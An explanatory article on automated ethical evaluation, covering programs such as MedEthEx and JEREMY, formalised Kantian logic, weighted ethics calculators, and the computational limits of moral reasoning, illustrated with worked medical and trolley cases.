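# Can an AI judge moral options on their merits? Automated ethical evaluation and its critics

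## What it means for a machine to judge an option on its merits

Automated ethical evaluation uses computer programs to judge moral choices. Such a program takes a description of someone's options and returns a verdict, a ranking or a score. Researchers have built these programs since the early 2000s, at first for narrow problems and with numbers that people typed in by hand. Many people now ask language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* that these models already give personal moral advice to millions of users. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether any such system can judge an option by what makes it right or wrong.

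Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, describe a patient with an infection that will probably kill him. An antibiotic is almost certain to cure it, but the patient, a competent adult, refuses the drug because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medication. His doctor can accept the refusal as final or try again to change his mind. Anderson and colleagues hold that the doctor should accept it, even though the patient will likely die, because the decision is fully his own and patients should have control over what others do to their bodies. They believe most medical ethicists would agree. Many readers will be somewhat inclined to disagree, since asking once more takes little effort and a life is at stake.

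### From a case to a verdict in five steps

A program that reaches this answer, or the opposite one, has to list the options, describe their morally relevant features, choose a standard, combine the features under that standard and return a verdict. The philosopher James Moor had a similar process in mind when he compared an "explicit ethical agent", a machine that calculates the best action in a dilemma, to a chess program. As Anderson and Anderson summarize the comparison in *Machine Ethics*, the chess program represents the board and the legal moves, and assesses each move by how well it serves the goal of checkmate. The rules of chess fix both the moves and the goal, but in the hospital case somebody has to supply the options and the goal.

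Anderson and colleagues allow two options, accepting the patient's refusal or trying again to change his mind. They leave out forcing the drug on him, and few people would object to that. But they also leave out looking for a remedy that his beliefs permit, or asking someone of his own faith to talk with him. A program of this kind cannot recommend an option that nobody entered, so whoever writes the list decides part of the question in advance.

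Next come the features. Anderson and colleagues describe each option by how far it satisfies or violates three duties: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy. A duty value is a whole number that records this, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. The antibiotic case looks like this:

| Option | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
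|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept | −2 | −2 | +2 |

People supply these numbers, and the one in the bottom right corner takes the most judgement. Accepting earns +2 only if the decision is fully autonomous, which means the patient must understand his situation and be sufficiently free of outside pressure and internal constraints. Anderson and colleagues count pain, the effects of medication and irrational fears among the internal constraints, so whoever enters the +2 has to decide that this man's religion is not an irrational fear. If they think it is, the +2 becomes a +1. Under the rule that the team's program MedEthEx learned from ethicists' answers, that change is enough to change the verdict to trying again. People therefore settle most of what they would argue about in this case when they choose that number, before the program calculates anything.

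Language models can read written descriptions of cases, so nobody has to enter duty values for them, but someone still has to write the descriptions. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models, found that the vast majority of studies used ready-made scenarios that highlight the morally relevant features.

The standard is usually a moral theory, or a mixture of theories, and three families matter most.

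Consequentialism judges an action by its results. According to utilitarianism, its best-known form, the right action is the one that produces the most happiness minus unhappiness, counting everyone affected equally. A second conversation with the patient takes a few minutes and may save his life, so a utilitarian has a strong reason to try again, unless the habit of pressing patients does wider damage to their trust in doctors. Critics usually object that the theory can justify killing one person to save five.

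The eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant judged an action by the principle behind it. His Categorical Imperative requires people to act only in ways that everyone could adopt, and he thought it also required respect for each person as a rational being. Such respect favours accepting the patient's refusal. But a Kantian could reply that offering him reasons once more also respects him as a rational being, and that only pressure or deception would wrong him. Anderson and Anderson (2009) note in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* that theories of this kind are accused of ignoring consequences.

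The British philosopher W. D. Ross thought that no single principle was enough. In 1930 he proposed seven prima facie duties, each of which holds unless a stronger duty overrides it in the case at hand: to keep promises, make amends, return favours, treat people as they deserve, do good, avoid harm and improve oneself. When duties collide, Ross leaves the decision to intuition. Anderson and colleagues admire the list but complain that this last move lets a person "rationalize doing whatever you feel like doing". Their own programs were an attempt to put a rule in intuition's place. (The three duties in the table come from a later scheme for medicine, which took over some of Ross's duties and added respect for autonomy.)

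Even with the standard fixed, the features must be combined. Suppose a programmer adds up the duty values. Trying again scores 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and accepting scores −2 − 2 + 2 = −2, so trying again wins, although the ethicists reject it. The programmer can fix this by multiplying the autonomy values by a weight *w* while harm and benefit keep a weight of 1. Accepting then wins when −4 + 2*w* is greater than 4 − *w*, or when *w* exceeds 8/3. But the only reason to choose such a large weight is to get an answer the programmer already wants. Anderson and colleagues doubt that any set of fixed weights can capture how duties relate, and they used a different sort of rule.

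Last, the designer has to decide whether the program should give one winning option, a ranking or a score, and what it should do when no option is clearly best. Anderson and colleagues propose that an automated ethical adviser return such cases to its human user. The description of a case may also leave out information needed to judge it. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) divides moral competence in language models into five abilities. Four are close to the steps above: identifying relevant features, weighting them, attaching reasons to them and reaching a judgement. The other is noticing that information is missing. In the hospital case, a good answer might be to find out what the patient has understood, and the designer has to decide whether the program may give that answer instead of a verdict.

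### What "on its merits" requires

An option's merits are the features that bear on whether it is right, not how someone words it or who gains from the verdict. A judgment on the merits must meet at least two conditions.

One sign that a machine judges an option on its merits is invariance, which means that its verdict stays the same when only morally irrelevant details change. The program should give the same answer if the patient has a different surname, if the two options are listed in the other order, or if his religion is swapped for another with the same prohibition. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly describes bias as the influence of a characteristic irrelevant to the matter at hand. The evidence on language models is mixed. Kilov and colleagues added distracting stories, irrelevant details and unrelated chat histories to moral cases, and found that eight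 models still named substantially the same relevant features. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that retelling a case from another perspective flipped between 21 and 27 per cent of verdicts. The two results are compatible, since a model can identify the same features and still weigh them differently. It is also debatable whether a change of perspective is always morally irrelevant.

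The other condition is sensitivity, which means that the verdict changes when something morally relevant changes enough to matter. It is needed because a program that prints "accept" in every case would pass every test of invariance. Suppose the patient refuses the same antibiotic because he has heard a false rumour that it is poisonous. His refusal no longer rests on an adequate understanding and his life is still at stake, so the doctor should now try again. But some morally relevant changes are too small to alter the verdict. In their 2009 article, Anderson and Anderson give a milder version of the religious refusal, in which the antibiotic would only prevent complications that are unlikely to be severe. The amount of harm is relevant, but the doctor should accept the refusal in both versions because the patient's decision is fully autonomous in both.

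Neither condition specifies which features are relevant. John Stuart Mill's definition of impartiality has the same problem, since he defined it, roughly, as being influenced only by the considerations that ought to influence the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) treats Mill's formula as circular, and the same worry applies to machines. Someone who cares only about welfare will think the source of the patient's refusal matters only if it affects how people fare, while someone who cares about autonomy will think it decides the case. They can watch the same program give the same answers and disagree about whether it judged on the merits.

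The judge should also have no stake in the result. The American philosopher John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, counted a moral judgement as evidence only if the judge would not suffer for it or gain from it in any immediate and personal way. A doctor who fears a lawsuit if the patient dies does not meet that condition. Anderson and Anderson think the problem is general, because people who face conflicting duties tend to stress whichever duty suits them. A program has no career to protect, but the company that sells it has its own interests.

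Having no stake in a decision is not enough to judge it well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a parent who tosses a coin to decide which of two sons will inherit an heirloom. The coin favours neither son, but if the parent has already promised the heirloom to one of them, tossing a coin is wrong because it ignores the promise.

People sometimes ask about the "ethical fitness" of a machine or its choices. The phrase is not an established technical term in this field; the Institute for Global Ethics' *Open Seminars and Training* uses it as a registered trademark for a one-day course for people. It can mean that an option is fit to be chosen, or that a machine is fit to judge. A machine can easily pick a fit option without being fit to judge. The program that always prints "accept" picks the option the ethicists considered right in the antibiotic case, but it should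 not be trusted with decisions in a hospital.

### Where the idea comes from

People hoped to replace moral argument with a procedure long before computers existed. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham measures a pleasure or pain by seven circumstances: its intensity, its duration, its certainty, its nearness in time, its chance of leading to more of the same, its chance of not leading to the opposite, and the number of people it reaches. To assess an act, one subtracts each affected person's total pain from their total pleasure, then adds up the balances. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this before every moral judgement, but he wanted people to keep the procedure in view and thought their judgements would be more exact the closer they came to it. Anderson and colleagues, who credit him with the phrase "moral arithmetic",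 programmed a simplified version called JEREMY. Bentham explains how to add intensities but gives no unit for measuring them.

Rawls starts from people instead of quantities. He selects competent judges by their intelligence, knowledge, reasonableness and sympathy. He does not select them by their verdicts, because using the same verdicts as evidence for moral principles would then make the argument circular. He keeps only their considered judgements, which they reach after careful inquiry, impartially, without fear of the consequences and without consciously applying a theory. Competent judges must also agree on these judgements over time. He then looks for principles that would reproduce the judgements case by case, though a principle can also persuade the judges that one of their judgements was a mistake.

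Anderson and colleagues modelled their method on Rawls's paper, but parts of his procedure suit machines badly. Rawls excludes judgements on hypothetical cases, but researchers mostly use such cases to train and test evaluators. He also requires a competent judge to know the interests in conflict, either from experience or by imagining what they mean to the people who have them. He did not think of his procedure as something to automate, and wrote that "there are no mechanical methods of discovery" for finding moral principles.

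The philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) holds that a moral judgement is correct if a suitably idealised onlooker would make it. This onlooker, which no human being could be, knows all the relevant non-moral facts, has no particular interests and feels no emotions. The description easily brings a computer to mind. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, 2021) connects the theory with AI that would help people avoid ignorance, confusion and bias in their moral judgements. Critics of Firth ask why anyone should trust a judge who is indifferent to everything. One can add compassion and practical wisdom to the definition, but then neither a person who lacks wisdom nor an engineer told to build a wise machine can work out what the observer would choose.

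Machine ethics became a research field around 2004 and 2005, when the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a symposium on it. It studies how machines themselves should behave, whereas computer ethics had dealt with how people use them. Anderson and colleagues hoped that programming a moral theory would also force philosophers to make it precise. Müller doubts that "machine ethics" names one consistent idea. On weak readings, a machine "has an ethics" without any capacity for reflection, which is less than people normally mean by the phrase. Strong readings require an artificial moral agent, and there may be none. An automated evaluator avoids at least part of this difficulty, because a program can return a verdict on the antibiotic case without being a moral agent. Susan Leigh Anderson chose to begin with programs that advise people partly because their builders do not have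 to settle the moral status of the machine.

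## Working out the verdict from a stated moral theory

The most direct way to build an automated evaluator is to write a moral theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's, into a program and have the computer work out each verdict by arithmetic or logic.

The best argument for this approach is that it makes the standard public. Patients, doctors and courts can read it before any case comes up and object if they think it is wrong. By contrast, the members of a hospital ethics committee may agree on a verdict for different reasons and write none of them down.

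Other people can also check the reasoning. *Formal Raising* (2026) describes work by Dennis and colleagues on autonomous systems that rank their available plans by ethical principles. They used formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Such a proof can establish that a system picks the most ethical plan available under a stated policy, whereas nobody can prove anything similar about a doctor.

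Such a program also treats like cases alike. A patient's surname, for example, cannot affect the answer if nobody enters it. Anderson and colleagues think an ideal program could follow utilitarianism better than a person could, because it would calculate strictly, be impartial and consider every possible action. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a defence of programming machines as utilitarians, adds that people favour those they love, get tired and stop deliberating before they have considered everything.

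### Adding up pleasure

JEREMY, the simplified version of Bentham's arithmetic that Anderson and colleagues programmed, needs very little from its user. For each action, the user names everyone it affects and estimates how each person will feel: very pleased (2), somewhat pleased (1), neither (0), somewhat displeased (−1) or very displeased (−2). The user also estimates how likely that is: very likely (0.8), somewhat likely (0.5) or not very likely (0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person and adds up the results:

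net pleasure of an action = sum over everyone affected of (amount × likelihood)

It returns the action with the highest total, or all the best actions if they tie.

Anderson and colleagues give no worked figures for the antibiotic case, so the inputs here are illustrative. Suppose the patient is the only person affected. If the doctor accepts his refusal, the patient will very likely die, which the user enters as very displeasurable (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6). If the doctor tries again, the patient might agree and recover, which would be very pleasurable but is not very likely (2 × 0.2 = 0.4). JEREMY therefore returns "try again", the opposite of the ethicists' answer. The calculation includes the patient's right to decide about his own body only as pleasure or displeasure.

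JEREMY takes only one amount and one likelihood per person for each action, so this calculation ignores the 0.8 chance that he refuses again. If he does, he still has a 0.8 chance of dying, which adds 0.8 × 0.8 × −2 = −1.28 and brings the total for trying again down to −0.88. Including this narrows the margin, but −0.88 is still better than −1.6, so the verdict here stays the same.

The same arithmetic favors killing one person to save five. If we again use illustrative figures, the victim contributes −2 × 0.8 = −1.6 and the five survivors contribute 5 × 2 × 0.8 = 8, for a total of 6.4. Refusing to kill scores −6.4. Anderson and colleagues mention a case of this kind to explain why most ethicists reject the theory. Anderson's group rejected it too, and went on to build programs that learn a principle from ethicists' answers.

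Some of JEREMY's faults come from its design rather than from utilitarianism. Its scale stops at −2, so a death counts no more than any other very unpleasant result. If three people would very likely be somewhat pleased by someone's death, their pleasure adds 3 × 1 × 0.8 = 2.4, which outweighs the victim's −1.6. A utilitarian would blame the measurement and use a longer scale. But a longer scale would not change the verdict in the case of the five survivors, as long as each life counts equally and the program adds them up. A utilitarian can reply that killings like this spread fear, which also belongs in the sum, or that the intuition against them is mistaken.

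### Testing a principle for contradiction

Kant's test requires no sums. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, turns it into a logic called FULL, short for Formula of the Universal Law Logic. FULL evaluates maxims, which are principles of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". Olson's main example is Karli, who wants to travel but has no money. She is thinking of promising to repay her friend Jan, with no intention of doing so. In FULL her maxim is:

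For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

The program first turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. Karli becomes "every person" and Jan, who appears only in the action, becomes "some person":

∀a₁ [Wills(a₁, HasTravelMoney(a₁)) → ∃a₂ Does(a₁, falsePromise(a₂))]

In English, the law is that everyone who wants money to travel makes a false promise to somebody. Karli has to will a world in which this law holds, and also will to act on her own maxim in that world. The program then checks for a contradiction. Philosophers disagree about what sort of contradiction Kant meant. Olson follows a reading that Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard defend. On this reading, a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

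The proof needs three background facts:

1. Someone besides Karli wants money to travel.
2. A promise to repay brings in the money only if the other person believes it.
3. People believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones.

In the imagined world, the other traveller makes a false promise. Nobody believes promises any more, so promising no longer brings in money. But to act on her maxim, Karli must take her promise to be a way of getting money. She therefore wills both that the promise gets her money and that it does not. The rules of FULL forbid this for a rational agent, so the maxim is impermissible. None of the three facts is a moral claim, so the program reaches this verdict without containing a rule against lying.

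The third fact is the weak point, because people keep lending money even though some borrowers lie. Taken literally, it also makes the universal law unnecessary, since Karli's own false promise is enough to stop everyone believing promises, and the contradiction follows even if nobody else lies. Olson acknowledges a related problem, raised by Powers in 2006, that a logic with only "all" and "some" cannot express that a practice like promising survives occasional failures. Olson plans to add words like "few" and "most".

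An earlier system, Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), put the same formula of Kant's into Isabelle, a program for constructing and checking proofs. Isabelle can list the facts used in a proof and write the proof out in readable form. Singh also wrote down properties that Kantian ethics ought to have and used Isabelle to look for proofs or counterexamples. The system did better on these tests than two other attempts to formalise Kant. Singh argues that Kant's theory is the most natural one to automate, but not that it is the best.

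Unlike JEREMY, FULL can take account of a person's purpose. Olson mentions a company that reduces pollution out of duty and another that does it for public relations. If the results are the same, JEREMY must give both the same score. One doctor might ask the patient again to find out whether he understands the risk, and another to protect himself from a lawsuit. They would be acting on different maxims but would not necessarily get different verdicts. Asking again would probably still protect doctors from lawsuits if they all did it, so the second doctor might pass the test too.

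Someone also has to describe the maxim. In Olson's example, Karli murders Jan, a rival for a job. FULL prohibits this maxim because if everyone murdered their rivals, Karli would be murdered too and couldn't keep the job securely. But if the user enters "Karli destroys a collection of cells", which is also true, the program may permit it. O'Neill and Barbara Herman have argued that choosing the right description probably takes moral judgement, and Olson calls the lack of this step a real limitation. Olson also leaves circumstances out of the maxim for now, because people could tailor them to get the verdict they want.

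### Calculators with more than one kind of value

Other designs return to numbers but score more than pleasure. One online forum post proposes an "ethics calculator" to guide advanced AI systems. It lists dozens of ways an action can create or destroy value, including deaths, pain, damage to property, lies, harm to animals and loss of self-esteem. The calculator gives each a weight and picks the action with the most expected value. The developer chose the weights by feel, and gave violations of rights large negative weights so that an AI would not commit them on a large scale for the greater good. The developer plans to run the calculator on many cases and adjust the weights whenever it gives a "crazy" answer.

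A companion proposal, the "conscience calculator", sorts wrongs into two levels and puts those too small to matter on a separate list. No number of lower-level wrongs can outweigh one at the upper level, so the calculator rates a lifetime of lying as less bad than a single murder. This avoids JEREMY's worst trade-offs, in which a few people's mild pleasure outweighs a death. The levels come from the developer's own conscience, which the developer then tried to make more consistent.

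The proposal does not settle whether to kill one person to save five. Intentional killing is an upper-level wrong, but so is failing to save someone right in front of you when you could do so with little sacrifice. The verdict therefore depends on the weights within that level, which the proposal does not yet set. Borderline cases are also a problem. The developer suggests that if an hour of a certain pain has a 1 per cent chance of belonging to the upper level, 1 per cent of its weight could count there, but even that would outweigh any number of lies.

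Aijaz, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Compass*, get their numbers from a language model. They collected 13,576 real moral problems from the discussion site Reddit and had a model pick out features of each, such as how severe the consequences were and whether the person meant well. The model also turned some of these features into scores. On a scale from −1 to 1, the scores of the most accurate of five models differed from human ones by 0.2 on average. Their Ethics Scoring Algorithm then takes a weighted sum:

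score = α × consequences + β × principles + γ × intention

The weights depend on which moral theory the user prefers for that kind of case. A weighted total close to zero counts as morally grey. The grey zone has a default width for each field (0.2 either side of zero in medical ethics) and widens when the weighted scores differ a lot.

Aijaz and colleagues try this on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. They give consequences a weight of 0.6, principles 0.3 and intention 0.1. Letting the five die scores 0.6 × −0.8 + 0.3 × −0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = −0.59. Sacrificing the one differs only in its consequences, which score −0.2, so its total is −0.23. Both actions are wrong with the default zone, but sacrificing the one becomes grey with the wider zone.

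### How much the inputs decide

Critics say that whoever supplies the numbers has already supplied the verdict. Another of Aijaz and colleagues' examples supports them. The trolley now threatens one person on each track, the decision-maker's closest friend and their sworn enemy, and the decision-maker may be a doctor who has taken the Hippocratic Oath. The scores are:

| Action | Consequences (weight 0.2) | Principles (weight 0.5) | Intention (weight 0.3) | Total |
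|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the friend | −0.7 | −0.6 | +0.6 | −0.26 |
| Save the enemy | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.64 |

Saving the enemy scores much worse, almost entirely because the table rates its intention as bad. It is hard to see why the intention would be bad, especially if the decision-maker is a doctor. With the same +0.6 for intention, saving the enemy would total −0.22 and come out slightly ahead.

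JEREMY has the same weakness. A second user might think, as reasonably as the first, that the patient will probably refuse again and die after an upsetting conversation, and so enter trying again as very displeasurable and very likely. Both actions then score −1.6, and JEREMY returns a tie.

Defenders can reply that the numbers are at least visible. Anyone who reads the table can find the −0.8, ask where it came from, change it and recalculate. People who judge by intuition seldom reveal which assumption decided their verdict. A hospital could also fix its weights before a case arises, so nobody could adjust them to suit a particular patient.

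*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* replies differently, arguing that putting numbers on values is less strange than it seems. Patients find it frustrating when a doctor asks them to rate their pain from 1 to 10, but with some urging they usually give a number. This is a fair answer to people who think moral numbers are meaningless. But a patient who rates pain compares it only with other pain, while the ethics calculator also has to put pain and lying on the same scale.

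Showing the weights also does not make them right. If the developer of the ethics calculator changes them whenever an answer looks crazy, the calculator cannot show that the developer is wrong about those cases. One answer the developer calls crazy is that nobody should have children because life involves suffering. Some philosophers defend that view, and changing the weights would rule it out without an argument. The method can still challenge the developer's intuitions, because a weight that fixes one case may produce an answer that looks wrong in another, and the developer then has to give up one of the two intuitions.

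### Which theory to program

People who agree on every fact about the patient can still disagree about which theory to apply. One response is to choose a theory and defend it. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* argues that people and machines both have one overriding duty, to bring about enough expected happiness. It imagines a medical program called HedonMed that counts a patient's autonomy as one ingredient of a happy life and overrides it in the rare cases where the patient's welfare requires it. At first, HedonMed's verdicts would mostly match those of medical ethicists, but as it gathered information, they might begin to contradict some of the ethicists' intuitions.

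However, doctors would stop using a program that gave answers they found inhumane, which would be a decisive reason for HedonMed to withhold such answers. Withholding them may be good utilitarian reasoning, but it gives up much of the appeal of direct computation, because a doctor could not tell whether HedonMed's verdict was the best option or only the best one that doctors would tolerate.

Another response is to run several theories and show where they differ. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, do this with a simplified version of Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. During the Spanish Civil War, interrogators ask a prisoner named Pablo where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. He first lies that Ramon is in Madrid, and later that he is in the cemetery. By a terrible coincidence Ramon really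 is in the cemetery, and the interrogators kill him. Taking each lie separately, and assuming that Pablo has no better alternative, the theories give these verdicts:

| Standard | "He is in Madrid" | "He is in the cemetery" |
|---|---|---|
| Never lie and never enable a killing (Kant) | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Lie only to those who do not deserve the truth (Benjamin Constant) | Permitted | Permitted |
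| Lie only if the truth would have worse results | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do what you expect to have the best results | Permitted | Permitted |
| Do what actually has the best results | Permitted | Forbidden |

The first standard also forbids telling the truth, because Pablo expects that to get Ramon killed, so it leaves Pablo with nothing he may say. The second and third agree here but give different verdicts when Icard and colleagues keep the rules the same and replace the interrogators with a good friend of Pablo's who has a private motive to kill Ramon. Under the second standard, their version of Constant's view, Pablo may not lie to the friend, who is not a murderer by nature and so has not lost his right to the truth. The third standard still permits the lie.

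This makes the disagreement clear without resolving it. Someone still has to pick a theory, or decide what to do when unsure which one is right. The verdict also still depends on the numbers chosen. Icard and colleagues assign −4 to a killing and −3 to other harm. Pablo expects the truth to get Ramon killed, and expects to be harmed himself for the cemetery lie when the interrogators find nobody there. Under their published rules, the third standard excuses the lie by one point, but it would forbid the lie if they had set other harm at −5.

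A conditional verdict can still be useful. If a hospital has publicly committed to respecting competent patients' refusals of treatment, a program can check whether the hospital does so consistently, and a patient's family can hold the hospital to that standard without settling whether the standard is correct.

### Whether the calculation can finish

A theory may also require more calculation than any computer can do. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) begins with the easiest version of the problem, in which the program is given the value of every action's result. Choosing the best single action is then easy, since the work grows only in proportion to the number of actions. Choosing the best combination is much harder, because two actions together can have effects that neither has alone. With *n* possible actions there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and many more plans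 if their order matters.

Suppose the hospital has ten possible steps, such as explaining the risk again, calling a chaplain or looking for another remedy. These give 1,023 combinations, or 9,864,100 plans if order matters, which a computer can easily check. Thirty steps give more than a billion combinations and about 7 × 10³² ordered plans, which is far too many to check one by one.

In practice the program must also predict the results. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of how events affect one another's probabilities. Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is NP-hard in general, which means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Approximating them with guaranteed accuracy is also NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, which Stenseke assumes and most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved, no fast method can solve every case. For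 some decisions with an unlimited future and incomplete information, no method, however slow, always finds the best policy. Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible.

These results concern the hardest cases. Stenseke points out that small problems remain easy and that networks with a simple enough structure allow fast calculation, although a simple network may misrepresent the world. The results are also stronger evidence that a program can't be perfect than that it can't be useful, since it could fall far short of the best possible plan and still do better than a tired doctor.

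But a program that stops early can give the wrong answer, and not just a less precise one. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, distinguish the breadth of moral reasoning, meaning how many people or groups and relationships it represents separately, from its depth, meaning how many steps ahead it looks. In their simplified model, the cost of a judgement with breadth *b* and depth *H* must stay within a budget *B*:

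α*b* + β*bH*ᵖ ≤ *B*

Here α and β are the fixed amounts of resources used per unit, and *p* is at least 1. If *p* = 1 and the budget is large, doubling the breadth roughly halves the depth the program can reach.

They illustrate the effect of depth with a small model of an online community that contains two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists or the connector as well. The scores measure how well the community does, and higher is better:

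| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

When the program looks two steps ahead, it sanctions both extremists and the connector. When it looks ten steps ahead, it leaves the connector alone because the longer forecast includes the backlash. Too little breadth causes the same mistake, because a program that treats the extremists and the connector as one group cannot sanction only the extremists.

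Kanwal and colleagues suggest that ethical theories are ways to save effort. Strict rules, for example, reduce the number of options to consider. On this view, a Kantian and a utilitarian may share the same goal and differ in how they pursue it with limited time to think. Many Kantians would reject this, because the model measures every strategy by the total welfare it produces. They think lying to Jan would be wrong even for someone with unlimited time to calculate.

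*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* adopts a practical way to handle the shortage of time from the philosopher R. M. Hare. When HedonMed cannot finish its calculation, it follows rules of thumb that have generally led to good results, then replaces their answer once it has the time and information to do better. People do something similar, and it is probably the best available policy. But it works only if the program can detect that its calculation is incomplete. The moderator program that looks two steps ahead finishes its calculation, so it does not fall back on a rule. A hospital program that looked only a week ahead would likewise miss that a patient might later stop seeing doctors because one kept pressing him.

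## Learning the rule from cases on which ethicists agree

Ethicists who disagree about utilitarianism and Kant often agree about what a doctor should do for a particular patient. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, used that agreement in their later programs. They gave the computer cases and ethicists' verdicts on them, and had it search for a rule that produced the same verdicts.

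In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) accept that ethicists disagree about some cases, but expect them to agree in many of the areas where autonomous machines are likely to work. This is partly because people find it easier to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another. If ethicists agree on enough cases, their verdicts imply a rule, even if no one has stated it. Ethicists would judge only the cases where their intuitions are clear, and the rule would extend their answers to cases they had not considered.

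### Four patients who refuse treatment

MedEthEx handles one dilemma, in which a competent adult refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Cases differ in how much harm the treatment would prevent (none, some or severe), how much it would improve the patient's life (not at all, somewhat or significantly), and whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible cases, and Anderson and colleagues trained the program on four of them. They took the verdicts from the work of two bioethicists, Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, and from their own project's ethicist.

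The first case is the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. In the second, a patient has a virus that must run its course. He refuses a medicine because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. His decision is not fully autonomous, but the medicine would only ease some symptoms, so little is at stake and the doctor should accept his refusal. The third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain, because he has convinced himself that he has no cancer. The fourth has a very large but harmless growth on his face, which has damaged his career and social life. He refuses simple, safe surgery, and his doctor thinks depression is the reason. In both of these last two cases, the doctor should try again to change the patient's mind.

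To compare the options, the program takes the duty values of the option that the ethicists preferred and subtracts those of the other. In the antibiotic case, for example, accepting has −2 for nonmaleficence and trying again has +2, so the difference is −4. A positive difference counts in favour of the ethicists' choice:

| Case | Verdict | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
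| 1. Antibiotic | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| 2. Medicine for symptoms | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Reversing the signs gives four examples of wrong answers. The program then looks for conditions that admit all the right answers and none of the wrong ones, using a technique called inductive logic programming. For the antibiotic case a single condition is enough. The four wrong answers have autonomy differences of −3, −2, +2 and +2, so a minimum of +3 keeps them all out. The other cases need more conditions, and the finished rule has four clauses. One option is preferable to another if any of these is true:

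1. It is better on autonomy by at least 3.
2. It is worse by no more than 1 on nonmaleficence, 3 on beneficence and 1 on autonomy.
3. It is better on nonmaleficence by at least 1, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2.
4. It is better on beneficence by at least 3, and worse on autonomy by no more than 2.

In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal is better than trying again by 3 on autonomy, which satisfies the first clause. Trying again is worse on autonomy by 3, which is more than any other clause allows. MedEthEx therefore returns "accept", whereas JEREMY returned "try again". In ordinary language, the rule is that a doctor should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and the patient stands to suffer any harm or lose a major benefit.

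Four verdicts are enough to settle 16 of the 18 cases. If the doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably kill the patient, he should also accept one when less is at stake, which settles nine cases. Similar reasoning from the other three verdicts settles seven more. In the remaining two, the refusal is not fully autonomous, and treatment would prevent harm but not otherwise improve the patient's life. The program outputs "try again" for both, but no verdict requires it to. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that their program is biased toward clauses that restrict as few duties as possible, and this bias produced the third clause, which leaves out beneficence.

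The verdicts in the four training cases do not show that avoiding harm is a stronger duty than doing good, although Anderson and colleagues take the learned rule as support for this view, which is Ross's. A rule that counts harm and benefit equally also gives the right answer in all four cases. It always accepts a fully autonomous refusal, and challenges any other refusal if the differences for harm and benefit add up to at least 4. The two rules disagree about only one of the 18 cases, in which the treatment would prevent some harm and do nothing else. This is one of the two cases that the program had to guess, though ethicists might well agree with its guess.

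### Why fixed weights fail

A simpler program that adds up weighted duty values can get the antibiotic case right if harm and benefit each have a weight of 1 and autonomy has a weight above 8/3. But then it gets the cancer case wrong, because trying again is ahead by a total of 4 on harm and benefit and behind by 2 on autonomy, so the program chooses it only if autonomy's weight is below 2.

Changing the other weights does not help. Call the weights *n* for nonmaleficence, *b* for beneficence and *a* for autonomy. The ethicists' choice must have the higher total in each case, which gives four conditions:

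- Antibiotic: 3*a* > 4(*n* + *b*)
- Medicine for symptoms: *a* > *b*
- Chemotherapy: *n* + *b* > *a*
- Facial surgery: *b* > *a*/2

The chemotherapy condition means that 4(*n* + *b*) is greater than 4*a*. Together with the antibiotic condition, this makes 3*a* greater than 4*a*, which is possible only if *a* is negative. A negative weight would be absurd, because respecting a patient's autonomy would then count against an option. It would also conflict with the second and fourth conditions, which require *b* to be less than *a* but greater than *a*/2. If *a* is negative, *a*/2 is greater than *a*, so no such *b* exists. Therefore, no fixed weights reproduce the four verdicts.

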